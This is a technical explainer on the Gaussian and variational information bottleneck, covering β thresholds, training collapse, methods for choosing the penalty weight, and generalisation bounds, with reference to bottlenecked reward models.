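Keeping information only in the strongest direction at first reveals more about Y than spreading it across all four. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) explains why by first rescaling the inputs so that every direction has the same spread. A reading of X with a given amount of noise then carries the same number of nats about X in any direction, but how much it reveals about Y depends on the direction. In the strongest direction, each nat about X initially adds information about Y at a rate of 0.9 nats, and this rate falls to 0.5 only once that direction holds 1.10 nats. Until then, information in the second direction would add less about Y per nat.

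The number of directions in Z jumps at each threshold, but the amounts of information change smoothly because each new direction enters with a gain of zero. Strong compression also exaggerates the differences between directions. At β = 0.3, the gains on the two strongest directions are 4.5 and 1.2, whereas canonical correlation analysis would weight them by their correlations, 0.95 and 0.71.

Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, point out that the directions in the formulas do not depend on β, which only sets the gains. Which direction drops out first therefore depends entirely on how well each one correlates with the target. This would be awkward for a reward model, since a spurious feature that predicts the labels well would outlast a genuine one that predicts them poorly.

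When the target Y is a single number, the Gaussian bottleneck keeps at most one direction of the input, the best linear predictor of Y. If length and quality both contribute to that predictor, raising β adds noise to their sum and never removes length alone. Preference labels are not Gaussian, so this is an analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that raising β removes unwanted features one by one.

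### Thresholds when the data are not Gaussian

A similar threshold exists beyond the Gaussian case. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) call a dataset learnable at a given β if some Z scores better than a Z that carries no information about X. They prove that a dataset learnable at one β is learnable at every smaller β, so there is a single threshold. This threshold equals the largest possible ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z), which is also the steepest slope of the trade-off curve.

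That ratio is hard to compute, but Wu and colleagues show that the squared maximal correlation is a lower bound for it. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation between any function of X and any function of Y, so it serves the same purpose as ρ in the Gaussian case.

Label noise lowers the threshold, so a β that works on clean labels can leave Z with no information when the labels are noisy. For two equally common classes that don't overlap, with a fraction e of the labels flipped at random, their formula gives a threshold of (1 − 2e)². In the earlier example of a reader whose verdict matches an answer's quality 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.64, which is why a blurred copy of the quality bit did better than an empty Z at β = 0.5 but worse at β = 0.7. With 30% of labels flipped, the threshold would be 0.16, and with 40%, 0.04.

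The threshold depends on the easiest part of a dataset, which Wu and colleagues call the conspicuous subset. This is a large group of inputs with confident labels that are uncommon among the other inputs. When they applied their method to all ten MNIST digits, it separated out the easily recognised 1s. Just below the threshold, a model may have learned only to tell this subset from the rest of the data.

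To test the theory, they trained VIB networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with 20% of the labels flipped. The networks learned nothing above β = 0.31 (3.25 in the paper's notation), somewhat below the formula's 0.36. They identify limited capacity as one cause. A network too small for the task leaves extra uncertainty about Y, which has the same effect as overlapping classes. Consistent with this, networks with 128 units per hidden layer needed a lower β than networks with 512. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, again with 20% label noise, the predicted threshold and the highest β at which a network beat chance were both 0.954.

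In *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, Wu and Fischer (2020) extended the analysis to lower values of β. They define a phase transition as a value of β at which the current best Z stops being a minimum of the loss and a nearby Z achieves a lower loss. This happens when β equals the squared maximal correlation between X and Y given Z. Each transition adds a nonlinear component to Z that is weaker than the existing components and unrelated to them, much as each threshold adds a direction in the Gaussian case.

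Wu and Fischer conjecture that classification with n classes has at most n − 1 transitions. Their algorithm found three for a four-class version of MNIST. The networks learned the classes in order from the cleanest labels to the noisiest, although they learned the noisiest class at a higher β than predicted. On the noisy CIFAR-10 data, the algorithm predicted nine transitions. Many matched visible jumps in accuracy, but the algorithm seemed to miss some jumps at lower β. Less compression didn't always help, since accuracy fell as β was lowered in a region just above β = 0.5. If the conjecture is right, a binary preference label has at most one transition, the point where Z starts to carry any information about the verdict.

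When labels have no noise, X determines Y, and an encoder can set Z equal to the label. This makes I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal to H(Y). The trade-off curve rises with slope 1 up to that point and is flat afterwards. The threshold is therefore exactly 1, and under the exact objective every β between 0 and 1 gives the same solution, so changing β within that range does not change how much information Z keeps.

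The Gaussian curve bends from the first nat, and the curve for text should bend too, since a passage rarely determines its next word. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), a study of language models as compressors of text, therefore goes too far when it computes a bound for next-word prediction and describes the straight-then-flat shape as the general case.

### The 2016 sweep on MNIST

Alemi and colleagues' results on handwritten digits were quite different from what the exact objective predicts. A person can read nearly all of the digits, so they come close to the noiseless case, and the exact objective should keep about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, enough to name the digit, at almost any β below 1.

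The version with a 256-dimensional Z was trained five times at each of a range of penalty weights. The lowest error rate was 1.13%, at a weight of β = 0.001, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network and 1.34% for one trained with dropout, a standard method that randomly disables units. That is 25 fewer errors than the ordinary network on the 10,000 test images. At smaller weights, the encoder's noise shrank towards zero and the network overfitted, making more errors on the test images than on the training images. Above about β = 0.01, the error rate rose sharply.

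The best results came with a rate of 10 to 100 bits, several times what naming a digit requires. Kudo, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck*, offer a way to understand this surplus. They analysed the VIB loss for a standard Gaussian prior, a linear decoder and equally common classes, after replacing the log-likelihood with a quadratic approximation around z = 0. For d classes, the best encoder under this approximation uses d − 1 dimensions. It gives each class its own mean, with the distances between means proportional to √(1 − β), and adds noise with variance β. The KL term for this solution works out at

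rate = ½ (d − 1) ln(1/β)

With ten classes, that is 45 bits at β = 0.001 and 30 bits at β = 0.01, both within the range of 10 to 100 bits that Alemi and colleagues measured. Yet Z holds at most 3.3 bits about the input, because the encoding depends only on the class. The remaining bits come from the mismatch between the prior and the actual distribution of Z. So the measured range doesn't show that a good digit classifier has to keep that many bits about each image.

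### Why the collapse came so early

In the solution Kudo and colleagues derived, the class means meet only at β = 1, the same threshold as in the exact theory for noiseless labels. The 2016 network failed at a β of roughly 0.01.

Alemi and colleagues explain the jump in errors by saying that less than log₂ 10 bits (about 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats) got through, too few to represent ten classes. This doesn't explain why the jump happened at β = 0.01, where keeping the 2.3 nats needed to name a digit adds a penalty of only 0.023 nats and can reduce the classification loss by up to 2.3 nats. In the approximate solution, the rate doesn't fall below 3.3 bits until β reaches about 0.6.

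Wu and Fischer attribute the mismatches in their experiments to the gap between the variational objective and the true one. This gap matters because the penalty depends on the shape of the encodings as well as on the information they carry. But Kudo and colleagues' solution already incurs the added penalty for shape and still separates the classes at β = 0.5, so a loose bound probably doesn't fully explain the mismatches.

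The remaining possible cause of an empty Z, one that carries no information about the input, is training. Wu and colleagues prove that an empty Z is a stationary point of the exact objective at every β. Something similar happens in a VIB network. Once Z is pure noise, the decoder learns to ignore it, and the encoder then gets no useful gradient from the task term. Gradient descent therefore does little to move the network toward a better solution, even if one exists.

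The starting values make this trap easy to fall into. As the previous section showed, a 256-dimensional encoder that begins with σ = 0.0067 has a rate of about 1,150 nats. At β = 0.01, the initial penalty is 11.5 nats, five times the largest reduction in loss that perfect classification could bring. At β = 0.001, it is 1.15 nats, about half that reduction. With the larger β, the early updates would mostly push the encoder towards the prior, possibly before the decoder had learned to use Z. Alemi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but two of their other results fit it.

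A version with a two-dimensional Z still predicted well at β = 0.1. With so few dimensions, a low-noise start incurs a much smaller penalty. The ImageNet model had 1,024 dimensions, but its σ started near 1, which keeps the initial penalty small. Its best weight was 0.01, at which it classified 80.12% of images correctly with a rate of about 45 bits, against 78.87% with no penalty. The ImageNet model also had an easier task, because its inputs were features from an already trained network.

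A difference in definition explains only a small part of the hundredfold gap. The theoretical threshold is the point where a model can learn anything at all, while the jump on MNIST is the point where it stops distinguishing ten digits reliably. These points can be far apart when labels are noisy, but they should nearly coincide when labels are as clean as MNIST's.

### A 2026 sweep with the features held fixed

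Tavakoli and Bose provide more direct evidence that training is at fault. They compared two ways of building a bottleneck at eight values of β, with ten random seeds, on four sets of small images (MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10). The first was the usual VIB, which trains the whole network from scratch at each β. For the second, they trained a convolutional network once without any penalty, froze it, and trained only a small compressor and decoder on its features at each β.

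Across the eight weights, the frozen version classified an average of 65.6% of images correctly, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary VIB. When the researchers pooled the four datasets, the figures were 67.1% and 57.1%. Most of the advantage came at strong compression, where the ordinary VIBs collapsed.

In principle, freezing the features cannot improve the best possible Z, because any Z that a compressor can compute from the features is also a function of the original image. If the version with frozen features is still more accurate, the likely reason is that end-to-end training fails to find solutions that exist. This inference isn't certain, because both versions minimise something other than accuracy.

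Tavakoli and Bose also prove that freezing does not raise the best achievable loss at any β if the features retain everything the input contains about the target. When the features lose some of that information, the increase in loss has an upper bound that holds for every β, but the bound is loose. With ten classes, it allows an increase of up to 0.41 nats when the features lose 0.01 nats of information about the label.

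The researchers estimate that the separation also cut the arithmetic needed for the sweep's training by a factor of 7.7, and it roughly halved the running time. The ordinary VIB had no clear advantage at weak compression either. At β = 0.036 and below, it had higher cross-entropy and its confidence matched its accuracy less well, although it reached a lower combined loss on the pooled test set.

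## Choosing the penalty weight and recognising a failed run

The thresholds in the previous section depend on the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody knows for text. Training can also fail well below them, so developers choose β by experiment. The methods differ mainly in how many models they require and in what the developer has to decide beforehand.

### Sweeping β on a logarithmic grid

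The simplest method is to train one model at each of several weights and compare the models on held-out data. A useful β can lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so most of the grid should increase by a constant factor. Kudo and colleagues use fifteen values: powers of ten from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², then 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. The top value, β = 1, is a useful control because an empty Z is optimal there for any data. If a fully trained model still predicts better than chance at β = 1, its penalty probably has a bug.

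The comparison between penalty weights should use the task loss or accuracy, without the penalty. The lowest total loss a model can reach never falls as the weight β rises, so choosing by total loss would favour the smallest weight on the grid.

A sweep requires no assumptions about the data and shows the whole trade-off, but it is slow. One VIB run on MNIST took Kudo and colleagues 528 seconds. At that speed, a sweep of fifteen weights would take 2.2 hours, or 22 hours with ten random seeds per weight.

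It is worth training with several seeds at each penalty weight, because with only one run a developer cannot tell a bad weight from an unlucky run. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, trained 20 models at each β and kept the one with the best objective. Tavakoli and Bose trained ten and averaged their results. Keeping the best of 20 gets closer to the best achievable value of the objective, but a developer who wants to predict how the next run will do can learn more from the average.

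### Raising β during training

A developer can also start with β near zero and raise it gradually to its final value early in training. This addresses the bad start described earlier, in which an initial rate of 1,150 nats at β = 0.01 gave a penalty of 11.5 nats. If β instead rises linearly to 0.01 over the first 10,000 updates, it is 0.0001 at update 100, and the same rate gives a penalty of 0.115 nats. The decoder then has time to learn to use Z before the penalty dominates the loss.

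Whether compression is increased or relaxed during training matters, because an empty Z is a stationary point at every β. A run that starts with heavy compression and then relaxes it may never leave that point, while one that starts with an informative Z can shed information gradually.

*Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this idea. The gradient of the loss is zero at the best encoder q for each β. Differentiating that condition shows how q moves as β changes. With β on the compression term, the equation is

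dq/dβ = −H⁻¹ ∇I(X;Z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to q. The equation breaks down where H has no inverse, which is how the paper looks for the critical values of β. Nobody can invert H for a network with millions of weights, but a slow ramp with ordinary gradient steps follows roughly the same path.

A ramp adds one more setting, its length. Checkpoints saved along a slow ramp provide a rough sweep over β from a single run, although each has had little training at its own weight. A ramp leaves the final objective unchanged, so it cannot make a β above the threshold work.

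### Fixing a budget and letting β adjust

Instead of choosing β, a developer can choose how many nats the encoder may spend. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, did this for discriminators, networks that learn to tell real examples from generated ones. After each gradient step on the network, their program updates the weight:

β ← max(0, β + α × (rate − budget))

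Here α is a small step size. A rate above the budget raises β, which pushes the rate down at later steps, and a rate below the budget lowers β. The table shows four updates with a budget of 5 nats, α = 0.001 and an initial β of 0.010. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Measured rate (nats) | Rate − budget | Change in β | New β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | +0.0070 | 0.0170 |
| 9 | 4 | +0.0040 | 0.0210 |
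| 5.5 | 0.5 | +0.0005 | 0.0215 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.0010 | 0.0205 |

Once the rate settles at the budget, β stops changing, and its final value estimates the slope of the trade-off curve at that point. If β falls to zero and stays there, the model uses less than its whole budget and the penalty has no effect.

Peng and colleagues used α = 10⁻⁵ and a budget of 0.5 nats to train a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements, and budgets of 0.1 or 0.2 nats for image generation. Telling two equally common classes apart perfectly takes 0.69 nats, so all of these budgets rule out a perfect discriminator, which would give the generator little to learn from. They also compared settings on imitating a running figure from video. A fixed β that was too small performed like no bottleneck, a large fixed β sped up early learning but finished worse, and the adaptive rule did best.

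The rule can raise β much faster than it can lower it, because the rate can be far above the budget but never below zero. With Peng and colleagues' settings, a rate of 1,150 nats would add 0.0115 to β at every update. If the rate stayed there for 100 updates, β would pass 1, where an empty Z is optimal. β can fall by at most 0.000005 per update, so returning to 0.01 would take more than 200,000 updates. Starting the encoder with σ near 1, or capping β, avoids this.

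A budget is easier to interpret than a weight, but it limits the rate, which includes the prior mismatch. A budget equal to the information a label requires will therefore usually be too tight. The budget also applies to the average over inputs, so a few unusual inputs can exceed it by a wide margin. Peng and colleagues point out that updating β with the largest violation instead of the average would enforce the limit on every input.

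### Training once for every weight

Kudo and colleagues' Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck, or FVIB, removes β from training altogether. It builds on their approximate solution to the VIB loss, in which β sets only the scale of the encodings and the amount of noise. For d classes, a network h(x) outputs d − 1 numbers, and training uses squared error to pull them towards a fixed target point for the correct class. The developer then picks any β between 0 and 1 and sets

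μ(x) = √(1 − β) h(x), σ² = β

with a fixed linear classifier on top, scaled by the same square root. The single training run took 439 seconds on MNIST, less than one ordinary VIB run.

Because β can now be adjusted in a finished model, an optimiser can tune it continuously on validation data. Kudo and colleagues did this on five datasets and measured the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 1.02% for FVIB tuned this way, compared with 1.72% for VIBs selected from the fifteen-value grid. FVIB restricted to the same grid had an error of 1.88%, so the improvement came from the fine adjustment of β. Accuracy hardly differed, at 92.4% for FVIB and 92.2% for VIB.

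FVIB has been derived only for classification with balanced classes. Its approximation also limits confidence (to 88% for two classes), which Kudo and colleagues correct by rescaling the outputs after training.

The frozen-feature method of Tavakoli and Bose, described in the previous section, is a partial successor because it trains the large network only once. They also tested a single network that receives β as an extra input. That network took 487 seconds to cover eight values of β, compared with 293 seconds for eight separate VIBs and 141 seconds for the frozen-feature method.

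Both shortcuts have a drawback if compression is meant to remove a spurious feature. With two classes, FVIB's h(x) is a single number, and β only rescales it and adds noise. With the noise switched off, the model ranks inputs in the same order at every β, so if h responds to length, changing β won't remove that response. Tavakoli and Bose's compressor receives only the frozen classifier's output probabilities, which for a two-way label would again amount to one number. Feeding it the activations of a hidden layer instead would give it more information to keep or discard.

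### Collapse

In a collapsed run, the rate falls to nearly zero and the task loss settles at H(Y), the entropy of the labels. This entropy is 0.69 nats for balanced preferences and 2.30 nats for ten equally common classes. The model gives every input almost the same prediction.

A Z that carries no information about the input has zero penalty, so its total loss is also H(Y). Any run that finishes with a higher total loss on its training data is therefore worse than one that ignores the input, even if its accuracy looks good.

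One way to find the cause is to load the weights of a successful run at a smaller β and continue training at the β that failed. If the total loss settles below H(Y), a better solution existed but the failed run didn't reach it, and a β ramp, a noisier start or frozen features may help. If the model drifts back to an empty Z, β is too high for that model and needs to be lowered.

Collapse can also be partial. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, found that performance on MNIST fell in steps as β rose, and that the steps matched the number of clusters in Z. When two classes share a cluster, the decoder cannot separate them. A table of true against predicted classes shows this, while the average loss may only look mediocre. For labels with little noise, Rodríguez Gálvez et al. advise lowering β gradually until the model returns to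 the previous step.

### Dimensions with almost no KL

Logging the KL for each dimension of Z often shows that most dimensions contribute almost nothing. This is usually harmless. In Kudo and colleagues' solution, a two-way label needs only one dimension, so a 256-dimensional encoder would leave the other 255 unused.

Switched-off dimensions are a problem when the task loss is also poor, because the encoder may have switched them off before the decoder learned to use them. The remedy is a lower β or a slower ramp. The total rate matters as well as the number of dimensions above some cut-off, because small values add up. For example, 256 dimensions at 0.01 nats each give a rate of 2.56 nats, which is more than it takes to identify one of ten classes.

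### Noise that stops mattering

When β is very small, σ shrinks towards zero and the network overfits, as happened in the 2016 MNIST sweep. The signs of this in the logs are a rate that climbs throughout training and a training loss that falls well below the held-out loss.

The remedy is a larger β. Setting a minimum for σ doesn't solve the problem, because the encoder can move its means further apart until the noise is negligible by comparison. Logging the spread of μ across inputs divided by σ, for each dimension, shows whether this is happening. Peng and colleagues tested noise without a penalty by adding it to the discriminator's last hidden layer. The humanoid's average joint error on a dance was 1.14 radians, close to the 1.31 without noise, whereas the full bottleneck reduced it to 0.40.

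Estimates of I(X;Z) become unreliable here too. Some researchers have measured compression in noiseless networks by sorting activations into bins. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that the rises and falls in these estimates are an artefact of the binning, which actually measures how tightly inputs with the same label cluster.

### A KL averaged over dimensions

Averaging the KL over the K dimensions of Z, instead of summing it, divides β by K. The run then looks like one with too little compression, but the logged rate is misleadingly small because it is also divided by K. A low-noise encoder with 256 dimensions would show an initial rate of 4.5 nats instead of 1,150.

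A developer can check that the code sums the KL over the K dimensions of Z by setting μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 in every dimension. The rate should be 0.82 × K, or 209 nats for K = 256. If it is 0.82, the code is averaging. Another sign of averaging is that the best β grows in proportion to K when the developer changes the size of Z. Averaging also loosens the budget. With the 128-dimensional Z that Peng and colleagues used for the humanoid, a budget of 0.5 on the averaged KL would allow a total of 64 nats.

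Summing over the dimensions fixes this. Multiplying a published β by K is a safe correction only if the original code shows which version it used.

### When the input determines the label

A sweep can also fail even when the code is correct and training is perfect. As the previous section showed, if the label is a deterministic function of the input, every β strictly between 0 and 1 selects the same point, the corner of the trade-off curve. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that all points on the rising part of the curve have the same objective value at β = 1, as do all points on the flat part at β = 0. Sweeping β therefore cannot trace the curve.

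They confirmed this on MNIST with a two-dimensional Z and an estimate of I(X;Z) different from VIB's. Across all the weights, the plain objective produced only three kinds of solution: one with no compression, one with a compact cluster for each digit, and one with an empty Z. The switch to an empty Z came at a β of about 0.45, although in theory it should come at 1.

Their repair is to square the compression term:

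maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)²

The best amount of information R now satisfies f′(R) = 2βR, where f is the trade-off curve. As R grows, 2βR increases but f′(R) never does, so only one R can satisfy the condition. On the rising part of the deterministic curve, where f′(R) = 1, this gives R = 1/(2β), so R should be 1 nat at β = 0.5 and 0.25 nats at β = 2. In the experiments, Z had ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

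The intermediate solutions were not very meaningful. One run at β = 0.5 gave the digits 1 and 7 a cluster each and merged the other eight, and other runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently. The objective measures only amounts of information, so it does not favour merging classes that resemble each other. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that a Z that equals the label some of the time and a constant otherwise scores just as well.

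Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues prove that any increasing, strictly convex function of I(X;Z) can replace the square. A steep exponential, exp(η(I(X;Z) − r)), keeps the information close to a target r over a range of weights and is an alternative to the budget rule. They used η = 200 to aim for 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions sorted by type. At that η, the exponential overflows a 32-bit float once the information is 0.44 above the target, so the code needs to limit the exponent.

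How much of this applies to noisy labels depends on the noise. Kolchinsky and colleagues bound how far the best Z can be from the corner when labels are nearly deterministic. For a balanced binary label at β = 0.5, with one label in a thousand flipped at random, the bound keeps I(X;Z) within 0.09 nats of 0.69. With one in a hundred flipped, it allows 0.61 nats either way, which rules out very little.

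Preference labels are noisier than that, so a plain sweep can reach intermediate points, though it may still skip them. Tavakoli and Bose solve the case of a label that matches a hidden bit 90% of the time, like the verdict on answer quality in the earlier example. The best Z copies the bit with random errors. Their formula gives the plain weights below. Kolchinsky and colleagues' conversion divides these by 2R, with R in nats, to give the squared weights.

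| Errors in the copy | Kept about X (bits) | β, plain penalty | β, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.63 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

With the plain penalty, the information kept falls from 0.92 bits to 0.12 when the weight increases by less than a factor of two. A grid of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would therefore give an almost perfect copy at the first two weights and keep nothing at the third. With the squared penalty, the same drop takes a 13-fold increase in the weight. Squaring is therefore convenient here, but not necessary as it is for deterministic labels.

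Kolchinsky and colleagues note that if every input occurs only once in the training set, the labels are deterministic on that set, even if a noisy process produced them. A network large enough to memorise individual comparisons can therefore behave on its training data as if the labels had no noise.

In a VIB, the squared penalty applies to the average rate and has the same gradient as a plain penalty with weight 2β × rate. At an initial rate of 1,150 nats, that weight is 2,300β, so a noisy start or a ramp matters even more. Squaring didn't improve accuracy in Kudo and colleagues' tests, where VIBs with and without it both averaged 92.2%.

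### What to log and report

Another person can judge a run if its record includes:

- The loss written out in full, with the term that β multiplies, the units, the size of Z, and a statement that the KL is a sum over dimensions.
- The latent prior and how the code fits it. Tavakoli and Bose estimate theirs from each minibatch during training, when the rate is not a guaranteed upper bound on I(X;Z). For evaluation they refit it on the training inputs and freeze it.
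- The task loss, the rate and the current β throughout training, on both training and held-out data, with H(Y) marked for comparison.
- The KL and the ratio of the spread of μ to σ for each dimension, together with the minibatch bounds on I(X;Z), which show how much of the rate is mismatch.
- Every weight and seed tried, including the collapsed runs, and the rule for choosing among them. Tavakoli and Bose fixed their eight weights in advance, used validation loss to choose when to stop, and gave 95% confidence intervals over ten seeds.
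- Accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration together. Averaged over weights, Tavakoli and Bose's frozen models and ordinary VIBs had nearly the same cross-entropy, 1.17 and 1.18 nats, despite a gap of eight percentage points in accuracy.
- Control runs with no bottleneck, with noise but no penalty, and with β = 1.
- Whether predictions at test time use a sampled Z or the mean.

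## Whether keeping less information improves generalisation

The usual argument for a bottleneck is that it limits overfitting. If Z carries little information about X, many training inputs lead to similar values of Z, and the decoder cannot learn a separate answer for each. The generalisation gap, which is the difference between the decoder's loss on new data and its loss on the training data, should then stay small. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) state the strongest form of this claim in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

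A model can have a small generalisation gap and still predict badly. If Z is empty, there is no gap, because predictions are equally poor on the training and test sets. Zhang, Liu and Tao (2018) make the same point about depth in *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning*. Their bound on the gap shrinks towards zero as more layers discard information, but in the limit the network does no better than guessing. Compression therefore lowers test loss only while it reduces the gap by more than it raises the training loss.

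### The argument works for the decoder

Suppose a developer fixes the encoder before seeing any training data, and Z takes one of k values. For a two-way label there are 2ᵏ possible decoders. A standard result then limits the gap in error rate for all of them at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √[ (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.022 for a Z with 8 values (3 bits). The bound rises to 0.19 with 1,024 values (10 bits). With 20 bits it is 6, which doesn't constrain an error rate because an error rate can't exceed 1.

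Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed a similar bound in 2019, in a chapter of *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), with 2 to the power I(X;Z) in place of k. Each extra bit in Z would then roughly double the number of examples needed. But mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when there are a very large number of rare values. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives an example in which one value occurs 99% of the time and a huge number of equally rare values share the remaining 1%. The entropy can be as low as 1 bit with more than 2⁹⁰ rare values. Nobody could collect enough examples to learn the labels of all these values, so the last 1% of errors can't be eliminated.

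Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a version for a fixed encoder:

gap ≤ G₃ √[ (I(X;Z|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n ] + G₁ / √n

According to the paper, the three G terms grow at most logarithmically with n. Fischer's conditional loss penalises I(X;Z|Y), measured here in bits, so information that predicts the label is not penalised. The bound also grows with the square root of I(X;Z|Y) rather than exponentially.

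People often cite an older paper for the same purpose, *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010). It bounds the error in estimating I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) from a sample when X and Y take finitely many values. It does not bound classification error, although Shamir, Sabato and Tishby argue that the two are linked when a program classifies a whole document from many words. For a fixed two-valued Z and a two-way label, their formula allows an error of 1.09 nats in I(Z;Y) with 10,000 examples, which is more than the maximum possible value of I(Z;Y), 0.69 nats. With a million examples, it allows an error of 0.16 nats.

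If the sample also determines Z, their simplest bound grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, so it is usable when X is a single word but not when X is a whole answer.

### The encoder can memorise too

In a VIB the encoder learns from the same data as the decoder, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues show why this invalidates the argument. In their example, the encoder outputs the correct label for every training input and 0 for everything else. Z is a single bit, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed 1 bit on any data. The decoder can output Z unchanged, which gives zero training error. The error on new data from two balanced classes is 50%. The 2019 bound would have put the generalisation gap below 0.02 for 10,000 examples.

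On the training data, this encoder is also an ideal solution to the bottleneck problem, since it keeps the label and nothing else, so the penalty does not rule it out. Training usually doesn't produce such a solution, either because a real encoder cannot easily represent it or because gradient descent does not find it.

Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a second term for a learned encoder. Write φ for the encoder and D for the training set. The main quantity under the square root becomes

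I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;D)

The new term measures how much information the trained encoder contains about its training data, D. If the labels are coin flips, an encoder that memorises 10,000 of them must contain at least 10,000 bits about D. The square root is then at least 0.83 before multiplying by G₃, so the bound no longer implies anything false.

VIB penalises only the information in Z, so raising β could increase I(φ;D), and even the sum of the two terms. Pretraining helps reduce I(φ;D), because an encoder that learned mostly from other data depends less on D. Freezing a pretrained network removes that network's contribution to I(φ;D), but a bottleneck layer trained on top of it still contributes.

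Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, derive the same split from the chain rule of information. With Xⁿ for all the training inputs and Zⁿ for their representations,

I(Xⁿ;Zⁿ) ≤ I(Xⁿ;Zⁿ|φ) + I(Xⁿ;φ)

The first term on the right is the ordinary bottleneck quantity with the encoder held fixed. They show that the second term is at most the average number of bits needed to write down the network's weights. This connects compressing representations with compressing models, but for a language model with billions of weights, this upper limit is enormous unless the weights have a very short description.

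### What noise does to the 2023 bound

*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* raises objections to the learned-encoder bound, and one matters a great deal for VIB. The term that replaces G₂ contains H(Z|X,Y), the randomness the encoder adds to Z. Adding this to I(X;Z|Y) gives

I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y)

So the bound depends on the total entropy of Z given the label. VIB reduces the mutual information by adding noise, but that noise increases the other term. For example, a 256-dimensional Z of pure standard Gaussian noise, recorded to two decimal places, carries no information about the input but adds about 2,200 bits to the bound.

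Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that H(Z|X,Y) is zero if the encoder is deterministic at test time and does not grow with n otherwise. But a deterministic encoder outputs the mean, and the rate does not limit how much information the mean carries. Either way, VIB penalises a different quantity from the one in the bound.

According to the same critique, G₃ may not stay small. It appears to include a number of terms that can grow like 2^H(Z|Y), which would bring back the exponential dependence the theorem was supposed to remove.

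The alternative in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* compares the representations of the training set and an equally large test set with a prior that treats the two sets alike. For K classes, the expected gap is at most

2 √[ (2M + K + 2) / n ]

where M is the KL divergence, in nats, for all 2n representations together. This reflects the structure of the encoder, which I(X;Z) does not: any reversible scrambling of Z leaves the mutual information unchanged, however hard it makes the decoder's job. It is also a demanding standard. For two classes and 10,000 training examples, the bound falls below 1 only if M is under about 1,250 nats, or 0.06 nats per example. Sefidgaran and colleagues refine this approach with the learned mixture priors described earlier. Their better accuracy is evidence for those priors, and not much evidence for minimising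 I(X;Z) as such.

### Measured correlations

Kawaguchi and colleagues also measured how well these quantities predict the gap in real networks. They trained 216 small networks on a five-class problem with two-dimensional inputs, holding the estimate of I(X;Z) near 1.5, and 540 larger ones on CIFAR-10 with no information penalty. The networks differed in architecture, weight decay, training data and random seed. The table gives correlations with the gap in loss. A rank correlation compares only how the networks are ordered.

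| Quantity | Small networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z\|Y), lowest layer | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), average over layers | – | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Whole network's information about D | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) + I(φ;D), lowest layer | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The small networks have a single measured layer. The sum does best in every column, as the theory suggests, but it barely beats the average of I(X;Z|Y) over layers by rank.

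None of this shows that reducing the information makes the generalisation gap smaller, because something else, such as weight decay, might reduce both. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a further 216 networks with a bottleneck penalty, and in these the information in Z predicted the gap less well, as often happens when a measurement becomes a target. They conclude that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way".

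Yang and colleagues measure prequential regret, which avoids estimating mutual information. They split the training set into blocks, train on the first few, then add the rest one at a time, recording the loss on each block before adding it. The regret is the total of these losses minus the final model's total loss on the whole training set. If 10,000 examples have an average next-block loss of 0.60 nats and an average final training loss of 0.05, the regret is 5,500 nats. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation gap.

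The regret is a useful diagnostic and needs no separate test set. The high correlation is less surprising given that each block is new to the model that predicts it, which makes the regret close to a sum of held-out losses.

### The bound in the InfoRM paper

Miao and colleagues give a theoretical guarantee for their bottlenecked reward model. In the notation used here, it reads

gap ≤ η^(L/2) √[ (2σ²/n) ln I(X;Z) ] ≤ η^(L/2) √[ (2σ²/n) ln |Z| ]

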